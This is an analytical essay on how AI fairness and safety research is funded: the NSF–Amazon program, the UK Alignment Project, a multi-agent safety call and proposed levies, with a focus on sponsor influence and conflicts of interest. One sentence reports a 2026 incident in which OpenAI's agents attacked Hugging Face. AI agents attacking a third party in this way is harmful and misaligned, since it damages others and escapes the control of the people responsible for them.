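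NSF also changed the wording on contact with Amazon's scientists. In 2019, researchers could tell them anything they intended to share widely, but the new wording limited this to what they intended to share "publicly". This excluded material that a team might circulate among colleagues but never publish, though Amazon could still hear about results before publication.

In 2019, Amazon could give teams computing infrastructure and software, including prototypes. In 2021, it could only refer them to software, computing and other support that was already publicly available. This change made teams less dependent on Amazon, but it also removed one of the better reasons to have a technology company as a partner, which is that it can provide resources teams can't simply buy.

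NSF highlighted only one significant change, to the size of the grants. Teams could now request $600,000 to $1 million, instead of $750,000 to $1.25 million, so that NSF could fund more projects with the money available. The 2021 call revised a 2020 call, which may have introduced some of the other changes. NSF never relaxed its main rule, and Amazon had no more access to the review in the last round than in the first.

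### What NSF funded with the money

The Amazon program supported 34 projects over three rounds, with 21 grants in the first two and 13 in the last, according to Amazon Science. ExecutiveBiz's *NSF Makes 11 Research Project Grants Under Amazon-Backed Fairness in AI Program* places the 2021 projects at nine universities. With eleven projects in 2021, the 2020 round must have had ten, more than the six to nine awards NSF had expected to make. By 2021, Kautz reported that the number of proposals had grown and that their subjects had broadened to include language, computer vision and criminal justice.

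The amounts are harder to establish than the number of projects. NSF expected to spend $7.6 million on each of the first and last rounds, but NSF (2022) then announced up to $9.5 million for the last round's thirteen projects. Amazon Science gives figures for individual projects, such as $625,000 for a team at Duke University and $331,698 for one at Michigan State. At least nine of its figures are below the $600,000 minimum in the call, so they probably cover only NSF's portion, as the figures on NSF's own award pages do. Adding them up would therefore underestimate the program's cost.

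The projects in the last round give some idea of what NSF chose when Amazon took no part in the selection. Duke's team worked on decisions about treating critically ill patients at risk of seizures, and a team at Bowling Green State University worked on explaining the risk scores that juvenile courts use. Other projects were closer to Amazon's business. The University of Illinois received a grant to make speech recognition work for people with regional accents or disabilities, and Columbia University received one for fairer algorithms in online auctions, pricing and marketing. The Columbia researchers started from evidence that such systems already discriminate.

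A critic could see the speech and pricing projects as a subsidy for research that Amazon needed anyway. A defender could reply that large companies' systems affect the most people in these areas, and that NSF was willing to fund work on discrimination in Amazon's own line of business. Both could be right. The selection rule can stop Amazon from favouring projects that suit it, but it was never meant to stop NSF from choosing such projects itself.

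In the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, NSF made eleven awards in 2023, worth $10.9 million in total. It had planned nine, worth $10 million. NSF's list of the eleven includes a Princeton team building a monitor that can step in when a robot or self-driving car is about to do something dangerous, a University of Virginia team that tests driving software on rare but realistic accidents, and a Harvard project on mathematical assurances that generative AI will not stray from its intended behaviour.

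NSF planned another nine awards and $10 million for the second round, which closed in January 2024. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, confirms that NSF selected researchers in both rounds. The meeting was also the program's annual gathering, and the agenda in *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, from Penn Engineering's ASSET Center, lists short talks by 21 funded investigators. That number of investigators is roughly what one would expect if NSF made about as many awards in 2024 as it had planned, but it isn't a count of awards, because at least two of them were partners on the same 2023 project.

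The largest 2024 grant that can be identified individually went to the University of New Hampshire for robots that learn from human demonstrations how to help older people stay in their homes. It was worth $1,499,417, just below the program's limit, according to the university's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*. Georgia Tech received $400,000 for its part in a joint project on systems that must withstand extreme events, according to its *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, a page on CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled machinery, gives the project's dates as October 2024 to September 2027. CPS-VO also lists an award to George Mason University for finding and repairing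 faults in self-driving cars that come close to crashing.

### Who applies when NSF chooses

A sponsor that leaves the choice to an agency also gets the agency's usual applicants. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, most of the researchers in the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program came from control theory, the study of computer-controlled machinery, or formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification. These fields have worked on the safety of aircraft, robots and industrial systems for decades, so their researchers were well prepared for a call that asked for precise safety specifications and rigorous evidence.

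They were less typical of the people who study large language models. According to NSF's summaries, only two of the eleven projects in 2023 were mainly about generative AI, the Harvard project and one at UCLA and the University of Illinois. Open Philanthropy had made its grant out of concern about advanced AI and may have hoped for more such projects. But it may also have valued the chance to interest established engineers in a subject they would otherwise have ignored, since it could already fund language-model researchers directly.

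The organisers of the 2025 workshop tried to correct the narrowness. They invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language models to join the funded researchers, and assigned one of the four working groups to attacks and defences, even though the original call had excluded research on security against adversaries. This is mild evidence that a program can broaden after the awards. It also suggests that merit review, however fair, couldn't by itself produce a balanced set of projects from the proposals submitted.

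### After the last round

NSF has archived both programs and no longer accepts proposals for them. Its page for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems names no successor. Grants already made can continue after a program closes. GrantEngine, a website that helps people find grants, lists an award for testing self-driving software on small model cars, with an end date of July 2027. The award's abstract credits the partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy. NSF announced the awards from the Amazon program and the first Open Philanthropy round before 2025, so those announcements don't show whether it cut any of them short in 2025 or 2026.

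The researchers at the 2025 workshop wanted public funding to continue. They argued that AI companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to profit from, which makes it a good subject for government-funded academic research. They called for an AI safety research program that would bring together people who study how humans use AI, machine-learning theorists, builders of large models and specialists in formal methods. Other organizations hosted the main joint AI safety programs that opened in the following eighteen months, the Alignment Project and the multi-agent call.

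## The view that partners should share the choice: pooled funds for alignment and multi-agent safety

Some funders want more say than Amazon had when it left every decision to NSF, a public agency. In the Alignment Project and the 2026 multi-agent call, researchers apply once, through one host, and the partners can then help decide which proposals to fund. People who favour this arrangement think that funders who bring money, models or expertise to a program should also bring their judgement.

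### Why funders would want a say

Each funder answers to different people for how it spends its money. Davidson reported that the Canadian AI Safety Institute set aside its contribution to the Alignment Project for Canadian research. A Canadian minister would probably have struggled to defend spending it abroad. A venture capital fund has to seek a return for its investors, so it can't buy shares in a start-up just because a panel of academics rated the proposal highly. Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropy, has to check that foreign recipients qualify for charitable money under US law.

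But a funder's duties only justify a right to refuse to pay for projects outside its remit. The funder can meet those duties without scoring proposals that someone else will pay for.

Several judges may also fund more varied projects than one would, which matters in a field with few large donors. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder of technical alignment and oversight research, and it supported only about $12 million of such projects in 2024. (Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder.) A researcher whose idea didn't appeal to one or two grantmakers had few other sources of funding.

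More judges could give a good but unusual proposal a better chance of being funded. If each of four funders has a 20% chance of backing it and they decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

The gain depends on the funders deciding separately and having different tastes. If they average their scores, a proposal that one funder loves and three dislike will lose to one that all four find acceptable. If they all consult the same experts, having four funders judge a proposal is little better than having one. Separate decisions also help bad proposals, since a project that three funders rejected for good reasons still has a chance with the fourth.

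The third argument is that each partner has knowledge that helps in choosing projects. A company that builds advanced models may know that its own staff have already tried a proposed method and failed, or that an experiment needs ten times the computing power in the budget. A specialist public funder is well placed to notice when a proposal repeats work it already funds. According to the UK government, when the Alignment Project launched, Nora Ammann of ARIA hoped that it would support mathematically rigorous assurances for AI, to complement work that ARIA was already funding.

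OpenAI accepts part of this argument. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it says that some alignment research needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, which outsiders often lack, but that AI companies have no particular advantage in many other kinds of useful research. It values independent teams partly because their ideas may not fit any one organisation's plans. A company's opinion is probably least reliable on those ideas. But OpenAI also calls the AI Security Institute "well positioned to direct alignment funding", which is closer to an argument for letting the host choose.

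### How the Alignment Project chose

The Alignment Project took applications in two stages, starting with a short expression of interest. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants had up to 500 words to describe the problem and their approach, another 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five relevant pieces of earlier work. The form opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September.

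The institute first checked that applicants were eligible and passed its due diligence. It then sent the expressions of interest to its "research sponsors", who are experts that assess and advise on projects but, despite the name, don't contribute money. They judged each proposal on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether it would produce something people could use) and the team's capacity to deliver, and a proposal had to pass on all five.

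The institute planned to announce the shortlist about a week after the deadline, which was very little time to review the more than 800 submissions it received. These would have totalled almost a million words if every applicant had used the full allowance. Some reviewing may have started earlier, because applicants could submit at any time before the deadline.

Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to write a full application with help from a research sponsor. The sponsor could suggest changes to the scope, methods and budget, point out risks, and check the application before the team submitted it. This is much more help than applicants for government grants usually get, and it probably mattered most to economists, physicists and others who were new to alignment.

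A separate panel assessed the full applications and made recommendations. The institute kept the research sponsors off this panel to avoid what it called "advocacy bias", the risk that a sponsor would argue for a proposal they had helped write. A selection board then made the funding decisions. Sponsors were not allowed to tell applicants the outcome.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

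| Stage | Who judged | Proposals considered | Proposals that succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | The institute's research sponsors | Over 800 | 101 | Under 13% |
| Full application | Independent panel, then selection board | 101 | 60 | 59% |
| Both stages | | Over 800 | 60 | 7.5% at most |

About nineteen in twenty of the unsuccessful proposals failed at the first stage, where the institute's own experts made the cut. This gave the host a remarkable share of the choice for a program with more than a dozen partners. The independent panel saw only about one proposal in eight. If the research sponsors shared a blind spot, a more open-minded funder at a later stage could not correct it, at least under the published procedure. Proposals also had to pass all five criteria, so one that was brilliant on four but weak on one was rejected, which worked against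 the varied bets that several judges are supposed to make.

The short first stage saved researchers a lot of work. Around 700 teams wrote only about 1,200 words before they were rejected, whereas NSF asks for a full proposal before its outside experts assess it. But unlike NSF, the Alignment Project gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback.

The research sponsors stayed involved after the awards. The AI Security Institute told applicants to expect monthly calls with their sponsor, and it tied payments to milestone reports. The same expert could therefore help shortlist a proposal, improve it and then follow the project to its end. An expert who knows a project that well can give better advice, but a team that disagrees with its sponsor about the research direction is in an awkward position. The institute invited teams with concerns about a sponsor to write to the program's general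 mailbox.

### What the other funders could decide

In its 2025 guidance, the institute allowed each funder in the coalition to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" after the independent panel's assessment and before the final funding decisions. In its answers to applicants' questions, it described this power slightly more narrowly, as additional scoring that "certain funders" might apply.

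At that point the partners included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The guidance therefore allowed a company that develops AI to read full proposals for alignment research and score them by criteria that applicants had not seen. NSF had refused to let Amazon do any of this. The guidance doesn't show that either company used this power, and Amazon Web Services may have had little reason to, since its contribution was computing credits.

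Some partners clearly kept their money separate. Brooks reported that CIFAR's four Canadian projects, led from the University of Toronto and the University of Alberta, each received $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. One team will use game theory to seek guarantees about groups of AI agents, and another will estimate how often language models fail in ways too rare for ordinary tests to catch. In Germany, the ELLIS Institute (2026) announced that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the AI Security Institute's parent department, would fund three ELLIS lead researchers for two years to study whether AI models can detect when someone is testing them.

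The recommended project length also varied with the source of the money. The institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the program in general, though the two-year ELLIS grant suggests that it applied the shorter range loosely. For applicants, the "pool" was mainly a shared application form and review, with different funders paying at the end.

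OpenAI described its own role differently from the guidance. When it announced its $7.5 million grant (about £5.6 million) in February 2026, it said the money did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and would only increase the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the program could fund.

The two accounts don't conflict. The institute wrote its guidance for the coalition of July 2025, which OpenAI had not yet joined. It planned to tell applicants its decisions by 19 November, three months before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI may well have joined too late to score any proposals. Even after OpenAI's money arrived, there were also more developed applications than grants, since 41 shortlisted proposals didn't win.

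OpenAI's statement, however, covers only OpenAI, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic, Microsoft or any other partner scored proposals. It also comes from the company whose influence is in question. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the institute's identified which projects OpenAI's money paid for.

Someone had to decide where the extra money went. If the selection board ranked the proposals and used the money to fund more of its list, OpenAI's preferences made no difference. If OpenAI picked from the vetted proposals, it had a real choice even though it played no part in the review. The natural reading of the company's statement is that OpenAI did not pick, but a published ranking or a list matching grants to funders would be better evidence. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that joined the coalition at the same time, helps administer OpenAI's grant, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether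 that role includes any influence over which projects are funded.

The guidance shows that the institute was willing to let partners, including companies, apply their own standards. If the institute ran another round under the same rules, which it thought unlikely for 2026, OpenAI could score proposals like any other partner. A funder that joins late and pays for vetted projects has much less influence than one that scores proposals, even though both count equally as partners in the program's publicity.

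### Conflicts of interest

In its one-sentence published rule on conflicts of interest, the institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts from the review of expressions of interest onwards, to keep the assessment fair. It didn't define a conflict, explain who would judge one, or commit to any particular remedy. Keeping the research sponsors off the final panel was a good rule that dealt with one specific conflict, but the institute published no ban on applications from funders' staff or from organisations that its advisers run. NSF was stricter in its program with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, where it barred the philanthropies' employees from any role in a proposal.

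The Alignment Project has seven expert advisers, but it's hard to tell how much power they have. The UK AI Security Institute expects them to "guide the direction and research focus" of the project, while the UK government's February 2026 press release described the project as led by the advisory board. Neither description includes judging individual proposals, and the advisers don't appear in the published account of the selection process.

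One of the advisers is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the first 60 grants. According to LawZero, he is also its co-president and scientific director. When the institute announced the grant, it named him as LawZero's founder but didn't mention that he was also an adviser to the fund. The government's list of advisers gives his posts at the university and at Mila, a Quebec research institute, but leaves out LawZero.

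LawZero is using the grant for what it calls Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe by design. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The institute listed the project first of three examples chosen to show the program's range, but didn't give the size of the grant. Even £1 million, the usual maximum, would be modest for LawZero, which had raised over $35 million by the time it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation.

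There are innocent explanations. Bengio is one of the most prominent researchers in the field, and a fund that excluded every organisation connected to a leading expert would lose good advisers or good applicants. LawZero's proposal closely fits the program's subject and could well have won on its merits. If the advisers only discussed broad priorities, Bengio had no vote to recuse himself from.

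Even so, an adviser who helps set the research focus can benefit from that role as an applicant. Relevance to the program's objectives was the first of the five criteria, and someone who had helped shape those objectives would know how to meet it. He would keep that advantage even if he left the room when the panel discussed his organisation.

The institute could answer most of these questions by publishing who took part in each decision and who recused themselves. Its guidance, answers to applicants, page on the advisers and announcement of the awards do not record any recusals or name the members of the assessment panel or the selection board. Keeping reviewers anonymous is normal and helps them to be frank, but a fund can still report that an adviser with an interest in an application took no part in assessing it.

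Other advisers had ties to AI companies. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, had joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, almost a year before the project launched. The government listed only his university post, both at the launch and in February 2026. OpenAI wasn't a funder at the launch, so his board seat gave him at most a general interest in the field. By February OpenAI was providing about a fifth of the announced total, so if Kolter was still on its board, the fund had an adviser who helped govern one of its largest backers.

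This sort of conflict is easy to miss because Kolter didn't need to do anything for it to arise. A fund has to recheck its advisers' interests each time it adds a partner, and a rule about conflicts in reviewing applications wouldn't necessarily prompt anyone to do that.

Sydney Levine, another adviser, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Google isn't among the Alignment Project's backers, but researchers who study the alignment of advanced models may well study Google's models. Buck Shlegeris is chief executive of Redwood Research, which itself works on AI safety. Such ties are probably unavoidable if a fund wants advice from people who know the subject. The government published Levine's and Shlegeris's main jobs but not Kolter's seat at OpenAI or Bengio's at LawZero, which it could have published just as easily.

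### Licences and publication

Researchers own any intellectual property they develop with Alignment Project money. In return, they give the project a free, worldwide, non-exclusive licence to use it, with the right to sub-license. The AI Security Institute also calls the licence "irrecoverable", which presumably means researchers can't withdraw it.

The institute didn't tell applicants whether this licence belongs to the British government, to whichever funder pays, or to all the partners in the Alignment Project, a coalition of governments, companies, philanthropies and investors. The difference could be worth a lot to an AI company. If every partner shares the licence, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon can all use the results of a project that only one of them, or none of them, paid for. Even if only the government holds the licence, its right to sub-license would let it pass the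 results on to companies. In the NSF program, by comparison, applicants knew from the call that Amazon would get a free licence to their inventions.

A broad licence has an advantage in AI safety that it lacks in most industries. If somebody invents a better way to stop AI models from deceiving their users, the public benefits when every developer adopts it quickly, without first negotiating with a university. This is a good reason to give many companies access, and it applies equally to companies outside the coalition.

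The Alignment Project's rules on publication were looser than those of the Amazon program, where NSF told researchers to publish promptly. The project set restrictions case by case, depending on who paid, and told researchers to check their funder's requirements before releasing results. The institute expected ordinary reporting rules to apply to most grants, but expected more concern about commercial secrets in projects backed by venture capital. It first told applicants that the terms of the funding agreement were not negotiable, then two weeks later changed this to "typically not negotiable", which may have given large universities some room to object.

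Start-ups could instead sell shares to the project's private investors. An investor in a company that sells safety tools has an obvious reason to want favourable results about those tools. In these deals only the investor is risking money, so it would be hard for anyone else to choose the projects.

### The multi-agent call

Schmidt Sciences manages the operations of the 2026 call on multi-agent safety, including applicants' questions and webinars, and no public agency has the role that NSF and the AI Security Institute had in the earlier programs. ARIA is the only government body among the partners, which also include Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation in advanced AI. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists Google.org as a supporter, separately from the main partners.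 The partners announced a joint ceiling of $10 million but not each partner's share.

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000, or between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious projects. Projects could last one or two years. At the maximum grant sizes, the money would cover 33 of the smaller projects or ten of the larger ones. Universities and non-profit organisations could lead projects anywhere in the world, while companies could join only as partners.

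The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* says that the parties jointly supporting the call will consider applications. The foundation didn't explain whether every partner reads every proposal, whether they vote, or whether each picks the projects it wants to fund. Under a vote, Google DeepMind could help defeat a project that another partner wanted to support, whereas that partner could still fund the project if each picks for itself.

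Seven criteria for judging proposals are public, including scientific quality, potential impact and whether the budget is reasonable. The most unusual is "philanthropic fit", which means that commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* explains that the call is for work that markets would not otherwise do, and it excludes commercial product development.

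This criterion makes a company's participation both more useful and more awkward. Google DeepMind knows better than any outside reviewer what AI companies are already working on, so it can spot a proposal that they would pursue anyway. But it could also gain by saying that research it needs depends on charitable funding, or that companies will pay for an inconvenient project themselves. The other partners would find these judgements hard to check without the company's information. Requiring at least one partner without commercial interests to agree with each judgement would help a little.

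Under the multi-agent call, applicants keep the intellectual property in their submissions, but an idea for an experiment usually has no patent to protect it. The published terms do not limit how Google DeepMind's staff may use what they learn if they read the applications. The published criteria and questions and answers also include no rule on conflicts of interest. One subject of the call is the security of the protocols that AI agents use to communicate, and its example is A2A, which Google introduced.

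The partners removed one possible source of favouritism by refusing all letters of support, including any from Google DeepMind staff. But the published rules don't stop a funder's employees from joining a proposal as a company partner, which could have a similar effect to a letter.

After selection, the partner or partners funding a project can add their own conditions, which they write into the award agreement if the researchers accept them. Researchers therefore apply without knowing whose money they will get or on what terms. Schmidt Sciences is the only partner whose usual terms appear in any detail. It caps indirect costs, such as administration and buildings, at 10% of the award. It typically pays through gifts and doesn't seek ownership of inventions.

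Schmidt Sciences funds longer projects one year at a time and doesn't guarantee the later years. It decides whether to continue after reading the team's annual report on its progress and finances. Researchers may find this uncomfortable, since a postdoctoral researcher can't plan around money that might stop after twelve months. Schmidt Sciences will, however, pay for several years at once when a university's rules or local law require it. Under yearly renewal, the funder's choice continues after the award, and a team that needs a second year of funding will probably consider what the funder finds interesting.

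The money normally goes to the lead researcher's institution, which pays any partners. A foreign university may have to prove that it is equivalent to an American charity before it can receive money from Schmidt Sciences. This check can take 90 days, and Schmidt Sciences pays for it.

Google DeepMind expected the partners to announce the awards in autumn 2026. They did not appear to have done so by early December, so it isn't yet clear which partner will pay for which projects, or whether researchers critical of Google's products will receive funding.

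## The view that companies should not pay for research on their own systems

In May 2019, Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, criticised the NSF–Amazon program in *Nature* while researchers were preparing proposals for its first round. He thought technology companies were spending money to steer the debate about AI ethics, and also cited Facebook's funding of an ethics center at the Technical University of Munich and an ethics board that Google had set up and then dissolved. According to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research*, he concluded that organisations working on fair AI "must be publicly funded, subject to peer review and transparent to civil society".

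The NSF–Amazon program already had peer review and published rules, so Benkler's complaint was mostly about the source of the money. He also wanted governments to make companies share data with publicly funded researchers through protected databases and to limit the industry's role on policy panels.

Other researchers had objected as soon as the call came out in March. Sarah Roberts of UCLA and Sean Munson compared the arrangement to foxes guarding a henhouse. Meredith Whittaker, a well-known critic of the industry, wrongly claimed in a post collected by Packt Hub that Amazon would review applications, which the call ruled out. Others welcomed the program, including Bill Howe of the University of Washington, who told the Seattle Times that federal money specifically for fairness in AI was long overdue, in a report republished as Government Technology's *Amazon's Role in AI Fairness Research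 Raises Eyebrows*.

### Influence without a vote

NSF's main defence was that Amazon had no part in selecting the projects. People who object to company funding think a sponsor can gain influence without helping to select projects. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) makes this argument by comparing technology companies with the tobacco industry, which set up a research committee in the 1950s after studies linked smoking to cancer. The paper suggests that funding academics can give a company a responsible public image, influence over universities' decisions and the questions scientists study, and contact with academics who may take its side.

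The tobacco comparison is less helpful on how proposals are selected. The industry's research council had distinguished scientific advisers, but lawyers usually controlled the funding, and they refused proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking. NSF's rule stopped Amazon from rejecting proposals in this way. The objection to company funding therefore has to rest on what a sponsor can gain even when it never sees a proposal.

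A company can gain credit by co-funding research with a government agency. Amazon's logo appeared beside NSF's at the top of the 2019 call for proposals. Nicholas Weber, who studied research funding at the University of Washington, had never seen a company's logo in the header of an NSF call, and he thought it dangerous. In its announcement, Amazon quoted Jim Kurose, the head of NSF's computer science directorate, as saying that NSF was "excited" about the collaboration.

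Amazon needed good publicity on this subject. Two months earlier, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had reported that its facial-recognition software was worse than IBM's and Microsoft's at identifying the gender of women and darker-skinned people. Amazon disputed their methods. By paying $3.8 million of the first round, Amazon could associate its name with fairness and with the country's main funder of university computer science.

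The tobacco industry used this kind of credit in court. Abdalla and Abdalla describe a 1990 trial in Mississippi in which jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the industry's council had supported. There is no comparable evidence that Amazon used its NSF partnership to escape liability or regulation. NSF answered Benkler by stressing the public benefits, including open-source tools, public datasets and papers that Amazon's competitors could also use. If the research is good, some undeserved credit for the sponsor may be acceptable.

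Critics also argue that researchers who hope for more of a company's money avoid annoying it. Weber described the mention of Amazon's own grant program in the NSF's call for proposals as "completely bizarre and novel". Many academics already have ties to technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla looked at computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto who had published on AI ethics or fairness. Of the 33 whose funding they could establish, 19 had received money directly from a large technology company. The number rose to 32 when they also counted graduate funding and past jobs.

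These figures show how many professors might have a reason to be careful, but not whether any of them changed their work. A single small award years ago counted as much as a laboratory's main source of income, and the four universities are unusually rich and well connected. Abdalla and Abdalla think people can absorb a sponsor's view of a problem without noticing, for example by coming to treat fairness as purely mathematical. They don't accuse the professors of dishonesty.

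Company money could also change who applies. Weber pointed out that researchers who refused Amazon's money on principle might stay away from the one federal program designed for their field. The program could then lose some of its sharpest critics, and reviewers could not correct for their absence. NSF could have reduced this problem by letting winners decline Amazon's share and covering it itself, though this would have about doubled NSF's cost for each of those grants.

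The last step is that the public agency may become reluctant to offend a sponsor it relies on. Abdalla and Abdalla give the example of Toronto's Vector Institute, an AI research center that got about a third of its money from industry and, in their view, stayed largely quiet about its funders' ethical problems. They concede that the funding may not have been the reason it did so.

NSF hardly depended on Amazon's money. Amazon's yearly contribution equaled about 0.04% of the agency's annual budget of nearly $8.1 billion, which seems too little to make NSF reluctant to displease the company.

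Dependence on access to models is a more serious concern. The UK's AI Security Institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation to test their models, according to a July 2026 Ada Lovelace Institute report summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In April 2026 the AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's unreleased model Mythos, and Anthropic also backs the institute's Alignment Project. Losing early access to a company's next model would hurt the institute more than losing a grant, so a company that provides both could put pressure on the institute without threatening its funding.

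Even so, the institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But outsiders can't easily tell whether an agency has softened a report or avoided a subject to keep a company's cooperation.

### Public money alone

The simplest alternative is for governments to pay for all of the research. A common reply is that public budgets are too small, and in 2019 the proposed federal budget would have cut NSF by more than $1 billion. Amazon's contribution would have replaced less than 1% of that cut. It is hard to argue both that Amazon's money was too small to influence NSF and that NSF couldn't have managed without it. NSF could have funded the fairness program alone by spending slightly less on something else.

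The better reply is that companies have resources governments can't easily buy. In *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, NSF defended the program by pointing to companies' datasets, computing capacity and staff who know how people use AI systems. In 2019 the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research, warned that universities lacked such resources.

In 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR the computing credits for the inquiry, worth about $400,000, for free. METR also worked with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. An inquiry without OpenAI's help would have been more independent, but METR would have needed another source for the $400,000.

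Benkler and his allies want the law to require companies to provide access, so that researchers don't have to rely on favours. Abdalla and Abdalla admit that critical research is almost impossible without access to systems that companies keep secret, and they want legislation to open those systems to unaffiliated academics. The Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed a British regulator that could compel access to models for testing. Under such laws, a company could not punish an unwelcome finding by refusing access next time, though it might still give researchers only the legal minimum, without the help from engineers that difficult experiments need.

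Weber proposed something less drastic. In VentureBeat's *Will Amazon's cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research*, he said Amazon should "just give money to the National Science Foundation". He also praised earlier partnerships in which Intel and VMware had supplied researchers with hardware and software. He objected more to the terms of Amazon's sponsorship than to company money itself. An unrestricted donation would remove the separate contracts and perhaps the logo, but Amazon could still stop giving at any time.

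### A compulsory levy

Under a levy, the law makes every company of a certain kind pay according to a formula, and an independent body decides how to spend the money. A company can't stop paying because it dislikes a study, as a voluntary funder can, and it can't ask for a licence to inventions in return for its share. It also gets no special credit, because its competitors must pay too. Companies could fairly complain that voluntary funding leaves the most responsible company with a cost its rivals avoid, and a levy answers that complaint.

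Governments already use levies to fund research in other industries. A budget bill published by the New York State Senate authorises the state's energy research agency to fund part of its research through an assessment on gas and electric companies. New York's RAISE Act will also require large AI developers to pay a proportionate share of the running costs of a new office that oversees them, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). This charge pays for oversight rather than research grants, but legislators could extend it to cover them.

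Several people have suggested a levy for AI safety research, mostly in a sentence or two. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the most prominent of them, the Stanford economist Charles Jones, proposed a tax on GPUs, the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. An older proposal, *Data Taxation*, would tax the data used to train models and spend some of the revenue on safety research. *Reducing profit motivations in AI development*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes using new taxes on AI companies to protect non-profit safety research if investment in AI falls. The Asset's *Taxing AI to serve public good* lists safety research among the possible uses for an AI tax, alongside electricity grids and worker training.

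Jones thinks current spending is much too low. Using a model, he estimates that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk. That is thousands of times the £27 million in the Alignment Project. But the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In about a third of his simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending did nothing to reduce it.

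The AI taxes that American politicians proposed in 2026 are not meant to fund safety research. One bill would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, to pay for housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of the biggest AI companies for a public investment fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). Ramzanali says that taxes could raise revenue, make data centers pay for their effects on communities, discourage layoffs and check corporate power (*34 Ways to Tax AI*, 2026). Safety research would have to compete with these aims for the money.

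| Proposal or law | What companies would pay on | Compulsory? | What the money would fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, in Gilson | GPUs | Yes | Safety research |
| *Data Taxation* | Training data | Yes | Redistribution of wealth and safety research, among other goals |
| Token tax bill, in Osmonbekov | Tokens | Yes | Housing, infrastructure and care |
| Sanders bill, in PYMNTS | Stock of the biggest AI companies | Yes | Public investment fund |
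| New York's RAISE Act | Share of the oversight office's costs | Yes | State oversight |
| Koivula and Tlaie | Spending on AI infrastructure and equipment | No | Independent assessments of AI models |

The most detailed plan in the table is voluntary. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors, and assessors would have to rotate between companies. The plan is meant to keep assessors out of the position of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked fraud at Enron while earning large consulting fees from it.

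Their fund would stop a company from choosing its own examiner, but not from leaving the fund after a harsh report. A law could make the payments compulsory without changing the rest of the design. The fund would then need a definition of safety research as well as of a qualified assessor, and companies would probably lobby over both definitions.

A spending rule is an alternative to a levy. In 2023, a group of leading AI researchers urged companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use (Insurance Journal, 2023). This could provide far more money than most levies, but each company would still decide what to study.

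A company that donates voluntarily can keep a lot of control over how its money is used. Anthropic's $200 million fund for research on AI's economic effects, for example, will support trials and evaluations of public policies that the company considers promising, according to Fortune (2026). If a levy raised the same amount, an independent body could spend it on studying policies that Anthropic thinks are bad.

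Levies also have problems. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable, so a levy on profits would miss the companies whose models most need studying. A tax on GPUs would reach them, but it would also reach universities that buy GPUs for safety research, unless the law exempted them. Legislators can also divert the revenue. A research body funded by a tax on AI has some reason to want the industry to keep growing, even if no single company can cut off its money.

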